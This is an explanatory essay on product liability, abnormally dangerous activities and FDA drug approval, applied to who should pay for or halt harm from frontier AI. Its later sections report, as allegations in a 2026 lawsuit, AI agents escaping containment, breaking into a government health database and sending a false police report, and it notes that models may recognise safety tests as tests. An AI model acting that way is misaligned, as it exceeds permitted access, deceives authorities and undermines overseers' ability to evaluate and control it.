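Louisiana's supreme court went furthest in making companies pay. Jean Halphen sued the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville over her husband's death, and a federal appeals court asked the state court whether the company could escape liability by proving that it could not have known of the danger. In *Halphen v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp* (1986), the court ruled that a company could not do so if its product was "unreasonably dangerous per se", meaning that a reasonable person would conclude that its actual danger outweighed its actual usefulness. Courts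 were to consider everything known by the time of the trial, including evidence that the product's benefits were smaller than they had seemed when it was sold. The claimant did not have to propose a different design.

Justice Dennis, who wrote the opinion, compared manufacturers with other people whom Louisiana law held strictly liable. A dog's owner had to pay for its first bite, even if nobody could have known that it would bite. He argued that it would be odd to be more lenient with a company that had distributed many dangerous products. This is a good argument for compensating victims, but the test does little to help a company decide whether to sell something new, because the company does not yet have the evidence a court will use.

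The legislature replaced the rule in an act that took effect in September 1988. Under the Louisiana Revised Statutes' *Manufacturer responsibility and burden of proof* (2006), a product is unreasonably dangerous "if and only if" it meets one of the listed grounds. Their *Unreasonably dangerous in design* (2021) requires a design claim to show that an alternative design could have prevented the damage. Their *Manufacturer knowledge, design feasibility and burden of proof* (2006) also gives manufacturers the defence that the court had refused Johns-Manville. The act did not apply to earlier events, so the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1994) still applied *Halphen* to an older case.

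### Whether courts can judge a whole kind of product

In a 1991 article, *Closing the American Products Liability Frontier*, Henderson and Twerski argued against category liability, which they called liability without defect. If claimants did not have to show that anything was wrong with a product, they could win by proving that it caused their injury, and manufacturers would in effect insure everyone their products hurt.

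Their other objection was that courts are the wrong institution to make these decisions. Toke explains this with the legal theorist Lon Fuller's notion of a polycentric problem, in which each decision affects many others. Making a car lighter, for example, saves fuel and affects pollution, but it may also raise the price or leave passengers less protected in a crash. A court hears mainly from one injured person and one company, and most of the people affected by its decision take no part in the case.

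Judges face this difficulty in ordinary design cases too, but there they can focus on how two versions of the same product differ. They can't do that when the question is whether a whole category of product should be sold. To decide whether above-ground pools are worth the injuries they cause, a jury would have to estimate how much people enjoy them, what those people would do instead on a hot day, and how many would be hurt doing it.

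Supporters of category liability, including the law professor Ellen Wertheimer, saw it as an extension of existing law. They argued that courts already weighed risk against usefulness, and that a product whose dangers outweigh its benefits is unacceptable even if nobody can improve it. Wertheimer also criticised the new Restatement for making claimants prove both that an alternative design existed and that the product's risks outweighed its usefulness. Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, replies that these are not separate requirements, because nobody can judge a design's risks and benefits without comparing it with another design.

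Green is right that the judgment requires a comparison. A court can compare a world with the product to one without it, counting whatever people would use instead, so it doesn't need another version of the same product to compare against. This comparison is easy for an exploding cigar, since nobody needs a substitute, and fairly easy for a Saturday Night Special, since better handguns exist. It is much harder for a product with many users and many uses.

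Another objection is that category liability is paternalistic. If adults know that a product is dangerous and buy it anyway, a judge who condemns it overrides their choice. Law professor Richard Ausness lists personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that may sometimes prevail over safety. Supporters answer that buyers don't always understand the risks, and that liability raises a product's price to reflect the injuries rather than banning it, so people who value it enough can still buy it. This answer is less convincing when damages would be large enough to drive every seller out of business. The objection is also weak when the injured person never chose the product.

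Carl Bogus, another law professor, defended the courts in *War on the Common Law* (1995). He thought judges could weigh a product's social costs and benefits, and that leaving the question to legislatures favoured industries with the money and organisation to block new laws. If a court makes a mistake, the legislature can reverse the decision.

The three reversals give some support to both sides. New Jersey and Louisiana restored the requirement for an alternative design, which suggests that their legislators did not want juries making these judgments. It doesn't show that the judgments were wrong, since industries can lobby for laws as well as against them. Maryland supports Bogus best, because a court's decision there came before a ban on the products it had condemned. The legislature could also have a board examine each handgun model before it was sold, which the court could not do.

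### Drugs that no informed doctor would prescribe

Section 6(c) of the new Restatement sets a separate rule for prescription drugs and medical devices. A drug's design is defective only if its foreseeable risks are so great, compared with its foreseeable benefits, that reasonable health-care providers who knew of both would not prescribe it to any class of patients. As in comment e, the test is whether any well-informed person would choose the product, but here the choice belongs to a doctor, who is supposed to keep the drug away from patients it would harm.

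Some drugs do fail, probably including the high-estrogen contraceptive that *Brown* would have protected. If the company's weaker pill suited every patient at least as well, an informed doctor would have no reason to prescribe the stronger one to anyone.

But a drug can pass section 6(c) even if it does more harm than good overall. Imagine a painkiller that kills one in every 200 people who take it for joint pain, although a safer drug would relieve their pain equally well. It also treats a rare disease that kills half its sufferers within a year, and cuts that death rate to one in ten, including deaths from the drug itself. Doctors prescribe it to 99,000 people with joint pain and to 1,000 with the rare disease:

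| Patients | Number | Effect of the drug on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pain | 99,000 | 495 more |
| Rare disease | 1,000 | 400 fewer |
| All patients | 100,000 | 95 more |

The drug kills 95 more people than it saves, but its design is not defective, because an informed doctor would prescribe it to the 1,000. Families of the 495 would have to sue on another ground, such as an inadequate warning to doctors, or sue the doctors themselves.

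This result makes sense because taking the drug off the market would save the 495 but condemn 400 others, whereas better prescribing could save both groups. Thalidomide, for example, caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it, but later proved useful against a complication of leprosy. The rule's weakness is that it judges the drug by how an ideally informed doctor would use it, even if the company knows that real doctors are giving it to the wrong people.

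The Nebraska Supreme Court rejected section 6(c) in *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche* (2000). Aimee Freeman took Accutane for acne and claimed that it caused ulcerative colitis and other illnesses. The court found no support in earlier decisions for a test that protected a drug if it was useful to any class of patients. It thought the imaginary reasonable doctor was an artificial standard that a jury would find hard to apply. The rule also treated a cosmetic drug with terrible side effects the same as a drug that cures a deadly disease, as long as each helped some group of patients. A company could defeat almost any claim by calling one expert to testify that the drug helped such a group.

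That last criticism is a little overstated, because the expert would have to persuade the jury that reasonable doctors who knew the risks would prescribe the drug, not merely that it helped someone. But the court was right that the rule makes design claims very hard to win. A drug treats many conditions in patients of different ages and histories, and the manufacturer needs only one group for which the benefits outweigh the risks. The Nebraska court chose instead to apply comment k case by case and to require the manufacturer to prove that its drug qualified.

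### A duty not to sell

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court has accepted a claim that a drug company was negligent merely by selling its product, a kind of claim that Page, in 1983, thought possible only in theory. Catherine Lance took Redux, a diet drug sold by Wyeth, for several months in 1997. Wyeth withdrew the drug that September. Lance died in 2004 of pulmonary hypertension, a disease of the blood vessels in the lungs. Pennsylvania did not allow strict liability claims over the design of prescription drugs, so her estate sued for negligence. Wyeth argued that the estate could sue only over a manufacturing flaw or an inadequate warning.

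In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it puts a drug on the market, or keeps it there, when it knows or should know that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration did not by itself remove that duty. A warning would not necessarily help either, because the only accurate warning for such a drug would be that nobody should take it. The court let the claim go ahead without deciding whether Redux, the drug in the case, was that dangerous.

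The threshold is close to that of section 6(c), since a drug that suits even one class of patients is presumably not too harmful for every patient. But under *Lance* the company's knowledge matters, and the duty continues after launch, so a company that had good reason to sell a drug at first may have to stop when the evidence changes.

A year earlier, the US Supreme Court had limited how far state law could impose such a duty. The case began when Karen Bartlett took sulindac, a generic anti-inflammatory drug, for shoulder pain. A rare reaction burned off about 60% of her skin or turned it into open wounds, and left her nearly blind. New Hampshire law let a jury weigh the drug's dangers against its benefits without proof of an alternative design, and the jury awarded her about $21 million.

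The manufacturer, Mutual Pharmaceutical, pointed out that federal law required a generic drug to have the same active ingredient and label as the brand-name version, so it could not have made sulindac safer or added a stronger warning. The federal appeals court answered that Mutual could have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling the drug. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected that answer five to four. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that a company can almost always avoid a conflict between state and federal law by giving up the activity they regulate. If that were enough, the rule that federal law prevails would mean very little.

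Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that New Hampshire had required Mutual to compensate people injured by an unreasonably dangerous drug, not to stop selling the drug. Mutual could treat that compensation as a cost of doing business, or leave the market if the cost was too high. Her description of the law is accurate, and supporters of category liability give much the same defence when critics accuse them of banning products. The majority worried that a jury in one state could, in effect, overrule a national regulator that had weighed the drug's benefits for all patients.

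The Court in *Bartlett* left open whether a state could impose liability for selling a drug that federal law itself prohibited as dangerous, when the regulator had not seen important new evidence. Lower courts have since disagreed about how far the decision protects brand-name manufacturers. In *Yates v. Ortho-McNeil-Janssen* (2015), a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a contraceptive patch and rejected the argument that the company should never have started selling it. *Bartlett* depends on a conflict with federal law, so it gives no such protection to a manufacturer that needs no federal approval for its product and is free to change it.

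## Danger to people who did not choose the product

A patient who is told about a drug's risks can usually refuse it, and one who accepts gets whatever benefit it offers. A bystander endangered by a product has neither that choice nor that benefit. A warning label does not protect bystanders, because they may never see it and could not decline the risk even if they did.

In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an apparently faulty drive shaft swerved into another vehicle, and the California Supreme Court let the people in that vehicle sue the manufacturer in strict liability. The court thought bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, because buyers can at least inspect a car or choose a different one. But a bystander still has to prove a defect, which is difficult when a product works as designed and nobody knows how to design it better.

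### A vaccine that infected other people

The live oral polio vaccine is the hardest case, because it both protected and endangered bystanders by spreading to them. The weakened virus multiplied in a child's gut and left the body in the stool for several weeks, so family members often caught it. This usually immunised them too, and health officials considered it an advantage of the vaccine. Rarely, the virus regained its ability to attack nerves and paralysed the child or someone the child had infected.

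The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 125 cases of paralysis from the vaccine in the United States between 1980 and 1994, when manufacturers distributed about 303 million doses:

| People paralysed | Cases | Doses distributed per case |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy recipients | 49 | 6.2 million |
| Healthy close contacts of recipients | 40 | 7.6 million |
| People with no known contact with a recipient | 6 | 50.5 million |
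| People with weakened immune systems | 30 | 10.1 million |
| Total | 125 | 2.4 million |

Almost half of the victims with normal immune systems had not taken the vaccine that harmed them. Some were close contacts of vaccinated children, and a warning could have helped some of these, since a parent who knew of the danger could get vaccinated first or take more care when changing nappies. Another six had no known contact with a vaccinated child, so a warning could not have helped them.

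Contacts who sued mostly had to argue about warnings. Emil Johnson caught polio after his baby daughter received the vaccine in 1975, and a Kansas jury awarded him $10 million. In *Johnson v. American Cyanamid* (1986), the state's supreme court reversed the award because it considered the vaccine unavoidably unsafe under comment k and the manufacturer's warning to doctors adequate. Dominick Tenuto caught polio from his daughter in 1979. New York's highest court ruled in 1997 that the girl's doctor had owed her parents a duty to warn them, and in 2009 a jury awarded Tenuto $22.5 million against the manufacturer. Each man's claim depended on what the manufacturer had told his daughter's doctor.

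The compensation scheme Congress created in 1986 for vaccine injuries also covers people who catch polio from someone else's oral vaccine, and they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

Federal health officials eventually removed the danger by changing vaccines. From 1997 they recommended two doses of the injected, killed-virus vaccine followed by two oral doses, and from 2000 only the injected vaccine. Mark Miller and colleagues had estimated in 1996 that a complete switch would cost about $3 million for each case of paralysis it prevented.

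The oral vaccine was no more dangerous in 2000 than in 1980, but its benefit to bystanders had shrunk. The last American outbreak of natural polio was in 1979, so by the 1990s the vaccine was protecting people mainly against virus that travellers might bring in. The case for exposing contacts to the risk without their consent was that, as a group, they were safer with the vaccine than without it. That argument is much harder to make for a product whose benefits go mostly to its customers.

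### Activities that care cannot make safe

Tort law has a separate rule for strangers injured by a dangerous activity. Because the rule concerns what a company does, a court could apply it without deciding whether an AI model counts as a product. Under section 519 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" is liable for the harm that makes it dangerous, even after taking the utmost care. Blasting with explosives is the usual example. Section 520 gives judges six factors to consider:

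1. whether the activity creates a high degree of risk to other people or their property;
2. how likely it is that any resulting harm will be great;
3. whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk;
4. how far the activity is a matter of common usage;
5. whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

No single factor is decisive, so it is hard to predict how a judge will rule on an activity that meets four of them. Section 20 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical harm, published in 2010, has a shorter test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and must not be one of common usage. The activity's value is no longer a separate factor, so a valuable activity can qualify, and the company must then pay for the harm out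 of its earnings.

Driving is dangerous but is not subject to strict liability under this test, because most people drive and expose one another to similar risks. The official commentary also treats gas mains as common usage because they reach most homes, even though a single company may run them. An AI developer could make the same argument, since very few companies train frontier models but a great many people use them.

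Judge Richard Posner gave the best-known explanation of the rule's purpose in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). In 1979 American Cyanamid shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, by rail from Louisiana to New Jersey. The tank car leaked in a railway yard near Chicago, and the authorities evacuated nearby homes. The railway that ran the yard had to spend almost $1 million on decontamination and argued that shipping such a chemical through a city was abnormally dangerous.

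Posner reasoned that negligence liability is usually enough for accidents that care can prevent, because a company that wants to avoid paying damages will take that care. If accidents would happen anyway, a company can reduce them only by changing the activity, moving it, doing less of it, or stopping it. A careful company has little reason to do any of this unless it is strictly liable for the accidents.

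Suppose an activity earns a company $100 million but will cause $130 million in expected harm to strangers, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a company that takes those precautions owes nothing, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm despite its precautions and expects to lose $30 million, so it stops. Economists call this an effect on the level of the activity, as distinct from the level of care.

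The railway company lost its strict liability claim. The leak seemed to have resulted from carelessness with the tank car, which negligence law could deal with. Sending the chemical around Chicago would have meant longer journeys, possibly on worse track, and might have caused more accidents. Posner also pointed out that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances. Acrylonitrile might be safe enough in a well-run factory but too dangerous somewhere else.

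A claimant suing an AI developer would likewise have to say which activity was abnormally dangerous. It might be training the model, using it inside the company, selling access to it or publishing its weights. A developer could move the activity by running the model only on isolated computers, or do less of it by giving fewer customers access or not releasing the model at all.

### Who should pay for harm from frontier AI

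The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*, that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. A negligence claim usually depends on whether the developer neglected some precaution, and Weil worries that nobody yet knows which precautions would make these systems safe. Renee Henson also defended strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI in a 2024 article.

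In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main rule, partly because it takes better account of benefits the developer can't charge for. If the activity in the example above also gave the public $50 million in free benefits, it would be worth $150 million in total and cause $130 million in harm. Strict liability would still stop it, because the company would pay for all the harm but collect only $100 million. This is a real objection to strict liability for a technology that might, say, speed up medical research. But governments can pay for public benefits directly, through grants or prizes, without making injured strangers bear the cost.

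Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, such as breaking into a stranger's computer, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. That would help a bystander who has no access to the developer's records. It might not help when the risk cannot be mitigated, because the developer could persuade the jury that it had taken every known precaution. The bystander would then have to argue, as Catherine Lance's estate did about a diet drug, that releasing the product at all was careless.

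Strict liability under the newer Restatement may not cover criminal misuse of a model. It applies only if the risk remains when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is not taking reasonable care. The rule seems to fit better when a model goes beyond its instructions.

Neither rule works well if the harm is larger than the developer can pay for. Nuclear power raised the same problem, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the American industry's liability for a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available to it (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but the cap does not limit the damage. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged a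 similar limit, telling investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, and the accident reveals a risk of something far worse, the court would add punitive damages reflecting that risk.

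As an invented example, suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, for an expected harm of $1 billion. A company worth $500 billion could pay only a twentieth of the damage, so it has reason to worry about only $50 million of the expected harm. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a related accident that does $50 million in damage. To make the company take account of the other $950 million in expected harm, a court would have to add $95 billion to the damages for the smaller accident.

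The company could pay that sum, as the proposal intends, but the award would be 1,900 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the right award would be ten times larger and exceed the value of the company. No court can make any award if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first.

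The proposal could also make developers more secretive. Ramakrishnan expects the fear of liability to discourage them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, although the public relies on them to do so. A company facing a $95 billion award over a minor accident would have a strong motive to hide the accident. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law alone can't govern frontier AI and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work in advance.

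### Stopping an activity before anyone is hurt

If nobody could pay the damages for a catastrophe, a bystander might prefer that a court prevent it. Courts can do this with an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. The usual basis is nuisance, an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land or with a right that the public shares, such as clean water. Judges may act against a nuisance that has not yet occurred, but traditionally only if it is highly probable, so people threatened by one that is merely possible have to wait and sue afterwards.

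The leading example is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). SCA ran a landfill for hazardous chemicals, partly inside a small Illinois village, with permits from the state's environmental agency. The site lay above an abandoned coal mine. Experts for the village testified that the ground could sink and let the chemicals reach the groundwater, and that some of the chemicals might mix and cause fires, explosions or poisonous gas. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered SCA to close the site and to dig up and remove the waste. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order. It accepted that landfills were useful, but found it highly probable that this one would cause serious injury.

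Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought the standard was too rigid. He thought courts should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe. This rule is more sensible, since a 10% chance of poisoning a village is worse than a 90% chance of a bad smell. It also makes it much easier to argue for stopping a frontier model, because even a small chance of a very large disaster might be enough.

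But Ryan's rule requires some way of estimating the chance of harm. The experts in *Wilsonville* could study soil samples and records of the mine. A judge asked to keep an AI model off the market would have to rely on tests that the model might recognise as tests, and on expert opinions that differ enormously.

An injunction is easier to get when the threat is specific. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it again to plan threats. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until another hearing in May. The model remained available to everyone else.

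### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court, seeking a much broader order. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the groups asked the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their best as of that date, and from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

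The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful or unfair business practices and lets courts forbid them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- building AI that equals or far exceeds human intelligence;
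- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers;
- releasing AI that its developers may be unable to contain.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance. Their evidence includes the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and later incidents in which AI agents allegedly got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' leaders, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

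The incidents show that present systems sometimes harm bystanders, but an order against hacking or weak isolation could address them without freezing all progress. Amodei's figure concerns a danger large enough to justify a freeze, but it is one person's estimate for the whole future of AI. A judge applying *Wilsonville* would want to know the probability that the next model from any of these companies will cause a disaster, and the figure doesn't provide that.

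The groups must also show that they are entitled to sue, and an earlier case failed at this stage. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the scholar Tamlyn Hunt wrote that he wanted to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures it had endorsed. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a federal court in Hawaii dismissed the complaint, relying on decisions that require a personal stake in the dispute, not just broad concern or expertise.

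California's statute requires private claimants to have lost money or property. The nonprofits claim they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so these groups have a better chance than Hunt of getting past the first stage.

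The nonprofits will find it much harder to win the injunction they want. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this injunction considerably weaker. He objects that the complaint tends to equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do.

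The order would also cover far more than models whose risks cannot be mitigated. The Illinois court closed one landfill after months of evidence about that site, and other companies could still bury waste elsewhere. The nonprofits want a judge to forbid every more capable system from five developers, including any that turned out to be safer than the models already on sale. The judge would have to decide whether a model that is better at diagnosis but worse at hacking counts as "more capable". Developers outside the case could carry on, which would reduce the safety benefit of the freeze, while the defendants' customers would lose just as much.

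Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the case as of 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response. Florida is also suing OpenAI, and EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* says the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, among other claims. In September the state made a narrower request than the one in that case, asking the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request is pending. A judge could grant it without deciding whether any future model is too dangerous to build, since the overseer would decide that for each model.

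## How drug regulators decide whether a dangerous drug may be sold

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already gives American drug companies the kind of oversight that Florida wants for OpenAI. Section 355(d) of title 21 of the US Code lists the grounds on which the FDA must refuse an application from a drug's sponsor, the company that wants to sell it.

### What the sponsor has to show

Justice Thurgood Marshall (1979), in *U.S. v. Rutherford*, quoted the main grounds. The agency must refuse a drug if:

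- the sponsor did not test its safety adequately, using every method that reasonably applies;
- the tests show that the drug is unsafe for the use on its proposed label, or do not show that it is safe;
- the agency has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe for that use;
- there is no substantial evidence that the drug does what the sponsor says it does;
- the label is false or misleading.

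The agency's own list of grounds for refusal, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an NDA* (a new drug application), had twenty entries in June 2026. Some concern poor manufacturing, untrue statements and sponsors that deny inspectors access to their records.

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug either because evidence shows that it is unsafe or because the sponsor, which has the burden of proof, has not provided enough evidence to tell. A harmless drug will therefore fail if its sponsor tested it badly.

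Substantial evidence means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which other experts could responsibly conclude that the drug works. A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, so letters from satisfied doctors are not enough. This standard is much more demanding than comment k, which would let a company sell an experimental drug if the limited experience with it was favourable.

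The most famous American refusal was based on missing evidence. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The law then required companies to show only that a drug was safe, and a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, thought the safety studies were poor. She repeatedly told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Early in 1961 she read a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug. She asked Merrell for more information about this, and for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy.

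Merrell had no such evidence. In November 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but few in the United States.

Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. If she had needed proof of danger to stop the drug, it would have gone on sale in 1960. But she was fortunate that the defects were discovered within about a year. A delay of that length would not have been enough to reveal the harm from DES, a hormone whose link to cancer in patients' daughters took decades to emerge.

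In 1962, Congress amended the law to require sponsors to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended the rule that a drug was approved by default if the agency ran out of time to review it.

### Safe for what, and for whom

In 1975 a group of terminally ill cancer patients and their spouses sued to stop the government from blocking shipments of Laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy. A federal appeals court sided with them, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" had no sensible meaning for people who would die of cancer regardless of treatment.

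The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Marshall observed that few if any drugs are safe for everyone in all circumstances, so the FDA usually calls a drug safe if patients can expect enough benefit to justify the danger. This definition works for dying patients too. A drug can be effective without curing anyone, for example by relieving pain or giving people a few more months, and those benefits may justify some risks.

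A harmless drug can also be unsafe, because a patient may take it instead of a treatment that would have worked. The appeals court had assumed that terminally ill patients had nothing to lose, but experts testified that doctors can often tell only in retrospect who was terminally ill. An exemption for the dying would also have covered every other drug, however toxic or useless. Marshall listed some earlier supposed cancer cures, including coloured floodlamps and a paste made with Limburger cheese.

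The patients' best argument was that a dying adult should be free to try a drug that is unlikely to work. Marshall left that question to Congress, noting that the law already allowed experimental use in regulated trials. A later National Cancer Institute trial of Laetrile in 178 patients found no substantial benefit, and some patients showed signs of cyanide poisoning. Congress gave patients a little more freedom in 2018. People with a life-threatening disease who have exhausted the approved treatments may now ask a company, without the FDA's permission, for a drug that has passed only the first stage of human testing.

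In 1996 the FDA declared that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The agency blamed tobacco for more than 400,000 American deaths a year, but it wanted to restrict advertising and keep cigarettes away from children rather than ban them. Tobacco companies sued, and in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), Justice O'Connor held for a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court that the FDA had no authority over tobacco.

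Justice O'Connor argued that drug law, if it applied to cigarettes, would require the FDA to ban them. The FDA may allow a dangerous product if its benefits outweigh its risks for some patients, as with many toxic cancer drugs. But if the agency finds that a product "cannot be used safely for any therapeutic purpose," it must keep that product off the market. Congress had passed six laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, so she concluded that it could not have meant drug law to apply to them.

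The FDA argued that a ban would be dangerous. Millions of addicted smokers would go into withdrawal, health services might not cope, and a black market might sell even more harmful cigarettes. O'Connor accepted that these could be good reasons against a ban, but they did not make cigarettes safe. The statute required the agency to weigh a product's benefits and risks for its users, not to compare the effects of a ban with those of continued sale.

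Justice Breyer and the other three dissenters thought it perverse to read the law as requiring a ban. They had the better argument about policy, because the restrictions that the majority blocked would probably have saved lives. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009. But O'Connor's distinction is still useful. A seller who argues that customers would otherwise buy something worse has given a reason not to ban the product, but hasn't shown that it is safe. The same is true of an AI developer who defends releasing a dangerous model by saying that a rival is about to release a similar one.

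The EU's 2001 directive on medicines states the test more directly. Under Article 26, authorities must refuse a drug if its balance of benefit and risk is not favourable, or if the applicant has not provided enough evidence that it works. Authorities weigh the drug's therapeutic effects against its risks to patients' health or to public health, so harm to people who don't take the drug can count.

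The American position on bystanders is less clear. O'Connor wrote of the risk "to the consumer", but the FDA sometimes considers other people too, according to its *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). It considers the risk of transmission when reviewing drugs for infectious diseases, and the risk of misuse and accidental exposure, including by people who were never patients, when reviewing opioids and other controlled substances. Congress has recognised its power to consider these risks for controlled substances.

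### The framework, applied to a tuberculosis drug

FDA reviewers set out their reasoning in a table called the Benefit-Risk Framework. Its rows cover the condition the drug treats, current treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each row, reviewers record the evidence, its uncertainties, and their conclusions. A final summary explains whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

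In December 2012, the FDA approved bedaquiline for tuberculosis that resists the standard drugs. The decision was difficult because more patients died with the drug than without it. *FDA approval of bedaquiline* (Cox and Laessig, 2014), written by two FDA officials, explains why the agency approved it. The table below arranges their evidence under the framework's headings and adds the CDC's description of the existing treatment.

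| Row | Evidence about bedaquiline |
|---|---|
| Condition | Resistant tuberculosis affected nearly 450,000 new patients worldwide in 2012. Without effective treatment, about 70% of people with the most infectious form of tuberculosis die within ten years. |
| Current treatments | Patients take four to six drugs with toxic side effects, for 18 to 24 months after their sputum tests clear. Some infections resist so many drugs that doctors can't put together an effective combination. |
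| Benefit | In an eight-week trial, sputum tests cleared in 48% of patients who added bedaquiline to their other drugs and 9% of those who added a placebo. In a longer trial, the median time to clear was 83 days with bedaquiline and 125 without. |
| Risk | In the longer trial, 10 of 79 patients on bedaquiline died, compared with 2 of 81 on the placebo. |
| Risk management | The label carries a prominent warning about the deaths and limits the drug to patients with no other effective treatment. The company must run another trial that measures survival. |

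The deaths did not show that bedaquiline killed people, but they could not be ignored. One patient given the drug died in a road accident. Five of the other nine seemed to have died because their tuberculosis got worse, as did both patients who died in the placebo group. The remaining four deaths had no common cause. Most of the nine died long after treatment (a median of 329 days after the last dose for eight of them), so it is difficult to see how the drug could have been responsible. But if bedaquiline had no effect on survival, a split at least as unfavourable as nine deaths to two would occur by chance in only about one trial in 40.

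The evidence of benefit was also incomplete. Clearer sputum is a surrogate marker, which doctors expect to predict recovery but which does not measure recovery itself. The FDA grants accelerated approval for some serious diseases based on such markers, on condition that the sponsor later confirms the benefit. The consumer group Public Citizen opposed the drug's approval, and BioWorld reported that the FDA disagreed with the group about both the marker and how much weight to give the safety risk.

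The restriction on the label is a more persuasive reason for the approval than the trial results are. Doctors could treat the patients in the trial with other drugs, so for them faster sputum clearance would not have justified a possible increase in deaths. Patients with no other effective treatment faced a high risk of death anyway, and could pass an almost untreatable infection to other people. The FDA had to assume that the drug would work about as well in these patients as in the trial patients. That assumption seems to have been right, since the World Health Organization later made bedaquiline one of its first-choice drugs for resistant tuberculosis.

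Under its guidance, the FDA accepts more risk and uncertainty when a disease is serious and has no good treatment, although the sponsor must still provide substantial evidence that the drug works. It accepts less for a mild disease, or for a preventive medicine that healthy people will take. If the benefits outweigh the risks for only one group of patients, the agency can approve the drug for that group. But if nobody can identify those patients in advance and the drug would do more harm than good overall, the FDA refuses it, even if some patients want to take the risk.

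The framework does not weight the rows or set a score that a drug must reach, so two reviewers could agree on every fact about bedaquiline and still disagree about whether to approve it. The table lets other people see where the reviewers disagree, which would be harder from a verdict alone that the drug is safe.

### Limiting exposure while knowledge is poor

Nobody can assess a drug's benefits and risks without giving it to people while its dangers are still poorly understood. American rules limit the harm by allowing more people to receive the drug only as the evidence improves.

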